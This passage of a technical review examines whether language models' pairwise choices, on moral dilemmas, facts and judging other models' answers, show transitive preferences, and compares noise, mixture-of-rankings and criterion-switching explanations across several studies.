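Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in a task, under four wordings and in both orders, and answered each version repeatedly. The test then looks for departures from strong stochastic transitivity:

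1. Estimate the choice probability for every pair.
2. Average each item's choice probabilities against the other 49. This average is the item's Borda count, and it puts the items in order.
3. For each triple, measure any shortfall. If the strong condition requires F to beat H at least 80% of the time, but F does so only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from a rule in which an item's chance of winning can only rise with its lead in Borda count, and see how large the average shortfall is by chance.

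In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained in all eight. Its size varied widely. It was typically about 9 percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but 0.02 of a point for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

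In one example, GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Noise of unequal size

Strong stochastic transitivity follows from a single ranking only if the noise is equally large for every option. Suppose F, G and H have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each utility varies independently around its mean with a normal distribution. The standard deviation is 0.1 for F and G but 2 for H. The choice probabilities are then:

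- F over G: 99.98%
- G over H: 60%
- F over H: 69%

The strong condition requires F to beat H at least 99.98% of the time, and F falls about 31 percentage points short, even though the order of the means never changes. This happens because H varies so widely that F and G beat it at nearly the same rate. A violation of the strong condition therefore rules out a single ranking with equal noise for every outcome, but not a model like the one fitted in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance.

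Something like this seems to happen with Denver, the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treats it as the third largest of the 50 cities and more often as the 41st. About 14% of triples that include Denver violate the strong condition, compared with about 6% overall. We could say that the model has several rankings of cities, or that it has one ranking and is very unsure about Denver.

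The two descriptions overlap. In the numerical example, H is momentarily last 60% of the time, first 31% and in between 9%, so we could also call this a mixture of three rankings. It is more useful to ask whether the options move separately or together. Suppose a chooser follows the ranking F, G, H, J half of the time and H, J, F, G the other half. F always beats G and H always beats J, but every other pair splits evenly. Independent normal noise can't come close to producing these choices, even with unequal variances. Because F always beats G, their means must be far apart relative to their noise, so H can split evenly with both only if H is very noisy. But H always beats J, so J must lie far below H, too far to split evenly with F and G.

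Clear majority cycles would also be evidence against independent normal noise, because under that model the option with the higher mean always wins more often. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore better evidence against the model than the average shortfall is. Chawla and colleagues' table of results does not give the number of such cycles.

The simulation in the fourth step also doesn't cover everything that "any single ranking" could produce. Suppose 40 of the 50 items have nearly the same strength and the other ten are far stronger and spread out. The best item may beat the second best 95% of the time, yet lead it by only 0.02 in Borda count, because both beat almost everything else. The strongest and weakest of the 40 similar items may be 0.10 apart, although the stronger one wins only 62% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry ranking can produce both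 results, but the simulation's rule cannot, because it gives the pair with the larger gap in Borda count the higher win probability. It is hard to say whether this makes the test too strict or too lenient.

### Position and labels

The analyses that hold the order fixed do not remove the effect of position. In each of them, the item that comes earlier in the researchers' list is always the first option, or always the second. Suppose a model scores F at 7, G at 12 and H at 0, then adds 10 points to whichever option it sees first. If the list runs H, F, G, the results are:

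| First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| F (7 + 10) | G (12) | F |
| H (0 + 10) | G (12) | G |
| H (0 + 10) | F (7) | H |

This is the cycle from the running example, produced by a single ranking and a constant preference for whichever option comes first. The main analysis controls better for position, because it pools both orders and a constant advantage cancels out. But it also pools the four wordings. An analysis that kept one wording and balanced the order would deal with both problems.

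Labels are a more serious gap. Chawla and colleagues assign each option a random letter and say that their result also holds after controlling for labels. But according to their published procedure, they draw the two letters once for each pair and keep them for every wording, order and repetition. If a model tends to choose the letter A over the letter Q, all its answers about that pair will lean toward the same option. The next pair has different letters, so an option favored in one pair may be disfavored in another. This could produce violations that repeat under all eight conditions, as the observed ones did. Chawla and colleagues suggest a separate check for label effects in an appendix but explain that they concentrated on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every question would solve the problem.

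### How many rankings the mixture model finds

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture model, in which the language model answers each question as follows:

1. It draws one of up to five rankings, with probability π for each.
2. With probability α, it ignores the ranking and flips a coin. This step allows for models that say they are choosing at random.
3. Otherwise, it chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, using the strengths λ that the ranking gives to the two items.

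The probability of choosing x over y is therefore a weighted sum over the rankings k:

P(x over y) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) λₖ(x) / (λₖ(x) + λₖ(y)) ]

To summarise the result, they calculate an effective number of rankings, which gives rare rankings less weight. For human choices in the moral dilemmas, they found three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which makes an effective number of 2.57. Three equally common rankings would make 3. The language models' figures were:

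| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The numbers are less precise than they look. Two are close to 5, the limit the researchers set, so a higher limit might have given higher figures. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The fitting procedure also failed its convergence checks for four of the 28 combinations.

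The eight entries of 1.00 are a problem for the argument, because the mixture model found only one ranking in cases where the earlier test had rejected a single ranking. One of these cases, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, had one of the largest shortfalls, at nearly 8 points per triple. Unequal noise or fixed labels may have caused the violations in these eight cases, but several rankings of the kind the mixture model can find did not.

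The best evidence for the mixture comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the statistical models to the rest and predicted the hidden pairs. The mixture usually did as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking or better, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Label effects can't explain these gains, because the letters for a hidden pair are unrelated to those for the other pairs. But unequal noise could, since a mixture can imitate one erratic item by placing it high in one ranking and low in another. The comparison doesn't include the obvious rival, a single ranking with a separate variance for each item. On jokes and populations, the gains were small or absent, although the mixture had more than one ranking for five of the seven language models on jokes and four on populations.

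The city population task also shows that an inferred ranking need not reflect a value. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the several rankings inferred from DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices are not different values. Chawla and colleagues describe the extra rankings as confusion in the factual tasks and as systems of value in the others. This may be right, but the distinction comes from what we know about the tasks, because the statistical evidence is the same in both. They acknowledge that no evidence beyond the choices has yet confirmed what the inferred rankings represent.

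For the moral dilemmas, they interpret the most common human ranking as protecting children and pregnant women, and the second as protecting high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first (correlation 0.68), but the rankings they found for Gemma 3 12B resemble neither. The human choices came from many people, so the three human rankings may belong to different groups and are not evidence that any one person switches between rankings.

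### Moral values, one prompt at a time

Wasson and colleagues tested mixtures of rankings more directly and mostly rejected them. Their options were one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans. They took each model's probabilities directly from its output, so there was no sampling error. For each of the 60 sets of choices, 12 per model, they asked whether the majority choices form a ranking, whether the model follows that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and whether some mixture of rankings could have produced the exact probabilities.

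| Model | Majority ranking | Followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

For the third question, they listed all 5,040 rankings of seven options and used a computer to search for weights on those rankings that reproduce the 21 choice probabilities. They call this the general random utility model. The name can be confusing because Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" for a single ranking with equal, independent noise, and a set of choices can easily fail one test and pass the other.

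Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the models draw on several rankings, but their test is strict. If a model chooses F over G and G over H 99% of the time each, and F over H 95% of the time, it almost always follows one ranking. Yet no mixture of rankings fits these rates exactly, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, and for a mixture this sum can't exceed 1. At least three of the eight sets with the most decisive rankings failed the mixture test, perhaps by a similarly small margin. Still, 13 passes out of 60 is far more than chance would produce, because mixtures allow only about 5% of all possible combinations of probabilities with five options, and no more than that with seven.

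Position may also explain many of the failures. Each set shows every pair in only one arrangement, so a constant bias toward the first option can create cycles, as in the example with scores of 7, 12 and 0. Wasson and colleagues' averages over all 12 sets combine different examples as well as different positions. A better check would average only the two arrangements of the same examples and test each of the 30 results. Anyone could do this with the probabilities they have published.

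Wasson and colleagues' finding that mixtures usually fail is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixtures predict well, because a mixture can predict better than rival models and still be wrong in detail. The studies also tested different systems, and Wasson and colleagues had to switch off reasoning, while several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reasoned before answering.

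The effect of reasoning on transitivity is unclear. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the standard axioms of rational choice, but fewer in models that used more reasoning. When models acted as judges, however, reasoning made cycles more common. Other training may also affect transitivity. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity, and that the only violations were in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions.

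Studies also classify the same behaviour differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks each question in both orders and counts an answer that changes with the order as a failure of completeness, not transitivity. A model that always picks the first option would therefore fail that study's completeness test but might appear to have cyclic preferences in another study.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

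Language models that judge other models' answers provide better evidence of stable cycles. Xu and colleagues found a few cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements that persisted whichever answer in a pair was shown first. Random errors are an unlikely explanation, because the judge would have had to make the same errors in both orders. The researchers suspect that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs, so that answers of similar quality can beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors.

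Xu and colleagues also count a much milder pattern as a subtle violation of transitivity. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, at 50%, but GPT-4-Turbo's beat Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time and GPT-4o's beat them 68% of the time. They call this a violation because two models that tie should do equally well against a third. Strong stochastic transitivity requires this, but the results could still come from a single ranking if some comparisons are noisier than others. The 50% is also rounded, and if GPT-4-Turbo's answers really won slightly more than half of the time, the results would satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

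Later judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports them in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates are not comparable with Xu and colleagues' rates for GPT-4-Turbo, because the study excludes as untestable some triples in which one answer wins twice. Such triples can't form a cycle, so excluding them raises the rate.

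An experiment by Tripathi and colleagues makes it more plausible that the criteria change between comparisons. They took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, without changing the content. The judge then reversed its preference about 35% of the time when comparing answers in pairs, but only 9% of the time when scoring them separately. If side features such as tone can decide a comparison, the judge may choose by tone in one pair, length in the next and flattery in the third. That could produce a cycle like that of the shopper choosing between boxes of ornaments, even without randomness.

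### Cycles built from different criteria

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, created cycles this way to get training data with cyclic preferences. They started from a collection in which every prompt has four answers, each rated on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They picked three answers and three criteria so that A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another and C beat A on the third. The training data recorded which answer won each comparison but not the criterion used.

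Suppose the ratings are:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose A beats B on helpfulness, B beats C on honesty and C beats A on truthfulness. Each criterion gives an ordinary ranking, and the choices appear to form a cycle only because the record leaves out the criterion. This is a clear case for relabelling to include it, since "more helpful than" and "more honest than" are different relations and nobody expects them to combine into one transitive relation. These labels also let us make predictions we can check, unlike labels that merely name an option's rival. If A beats B and B beats C on helpfulness, we can predict that A will beat C on helpfulness too.

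This differs from a mixture of rankings because the criterion depends on the pair. A judge who picked a criterion at random for each question would choose A over B only two times in three, and likewise for the other two pairs, so the three rates would add up to 200%. In Huang and colleagues' record, each rate is 100% and the total is 300%, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

They then trained preference models, systems that predict which of two answers people would prefer. One of these adds a cyclic term to the usual difference in scores:

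s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y)

Here r is an ordinary score for each answer, and c(y, x) = −c(x, y). The probability of preferring x to y rises with s and is one half when s is zero. In the simplest version, each answer also has a position on a circle, and c is the sine of the angle from x to y. If three answers have equal scores and sit 120 degrees apart, s is 0.87 for each answer against the next, and each beats the next about 70% of the time. These three probabilities add up to about 211%, slightly more than a mixture of rankings allows. An answer with a high enough score beats all the others whatever their positions on the circle.

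In one test, Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that was better than the other three on every criterion. Accuracy rose in two stages, first from about 50% to 75% and then towards 100%. Three of the six pairs include the best answer, so a model that gets those right and guesses on the rest scores 75%. A model with a single score per answer could get at most two of the other three pairs right, which would bring it to 83%. The result shows that a system based on a language model can learn a cycle and reproduce it reliably, so a cycle in a model's output need not come from noise or from switching between rankings. But the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such cycles.

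Huang and colleagues' model also beat its rivals on a standard benchmark by 0.85 to 1.23 percentage points. This is weak evidence that real preferences contain cycles, because Huang and colleagues found that the supposedly cyclic part of their model may also have captured some of the ordinary ranking. The gain could therefore come from the model's greater flexibility.

### Telling the explanations apart

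The existing results suggest different explanations for different models. GPT-5.2's decisive choices in half of its sets are good evidence that it has a fairly stable ranking within each of those sets. The predictive gains on moral dilemmas favour a mixture over a single ranking with equal noise. Some of the judges' cycles remain when the order of the options changes, which suggests that the judges apply different criteria to different pairs. To compare these explanations properly, researchers would need to test them all on one model, with new labels for every question and each order used equally often.

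| Explanation | Chances of F over G, G over H and H over F, added up | If the prompt names one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, independent normal noise | Below 200%, with no majority cycle | Still no majority cycle |
| Several rankings | At most 200%, with or without a majority cycle | A single ranking, if the rankings reflect criteria |
| A different criterion for each pair | Up to 300% | The cycle disappears |
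| A stable cycle on one criterion | Up to 300% | The cycle remains for that criterion |

A total clearly above 200% would rule out the first two explanations, and naming the criterion would then help distinguish the other two. If the total is below 200%, researchers could test whether a mixture or a single ranking with unequal noise better predicts held-out pairs. They could already do this with Chawla and colleagues' data, although the fixed labels would add some noise.

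None of this would show whether a ranking lasts longer than a single answer. Each question starts a new conversation, so if the model draws a new ranking every time, researchers see only one choice from each ranking. Asking all three questions in one conversation would not solve this, since the model might choose consistently just because it can see its earlier answers. Researchers could instead ask the model to write down how it will decide before it sees any options, then make three copies of the conversation and ask about a different pair in each. Each copy would start from the same written plan without seeing the answers in the others.

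Suppose the model uses the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox equally often. If the opening text fixes the ranking, the three copies' choices will never form a cycle. If each copy draws a ranking only when it sees its question, the choices will form a cycle for about a third of the opening texts. Writing down a plan might itself make the model more consistent, so the researchers should first check that its overall choice probabilities are the same with and without the plan.
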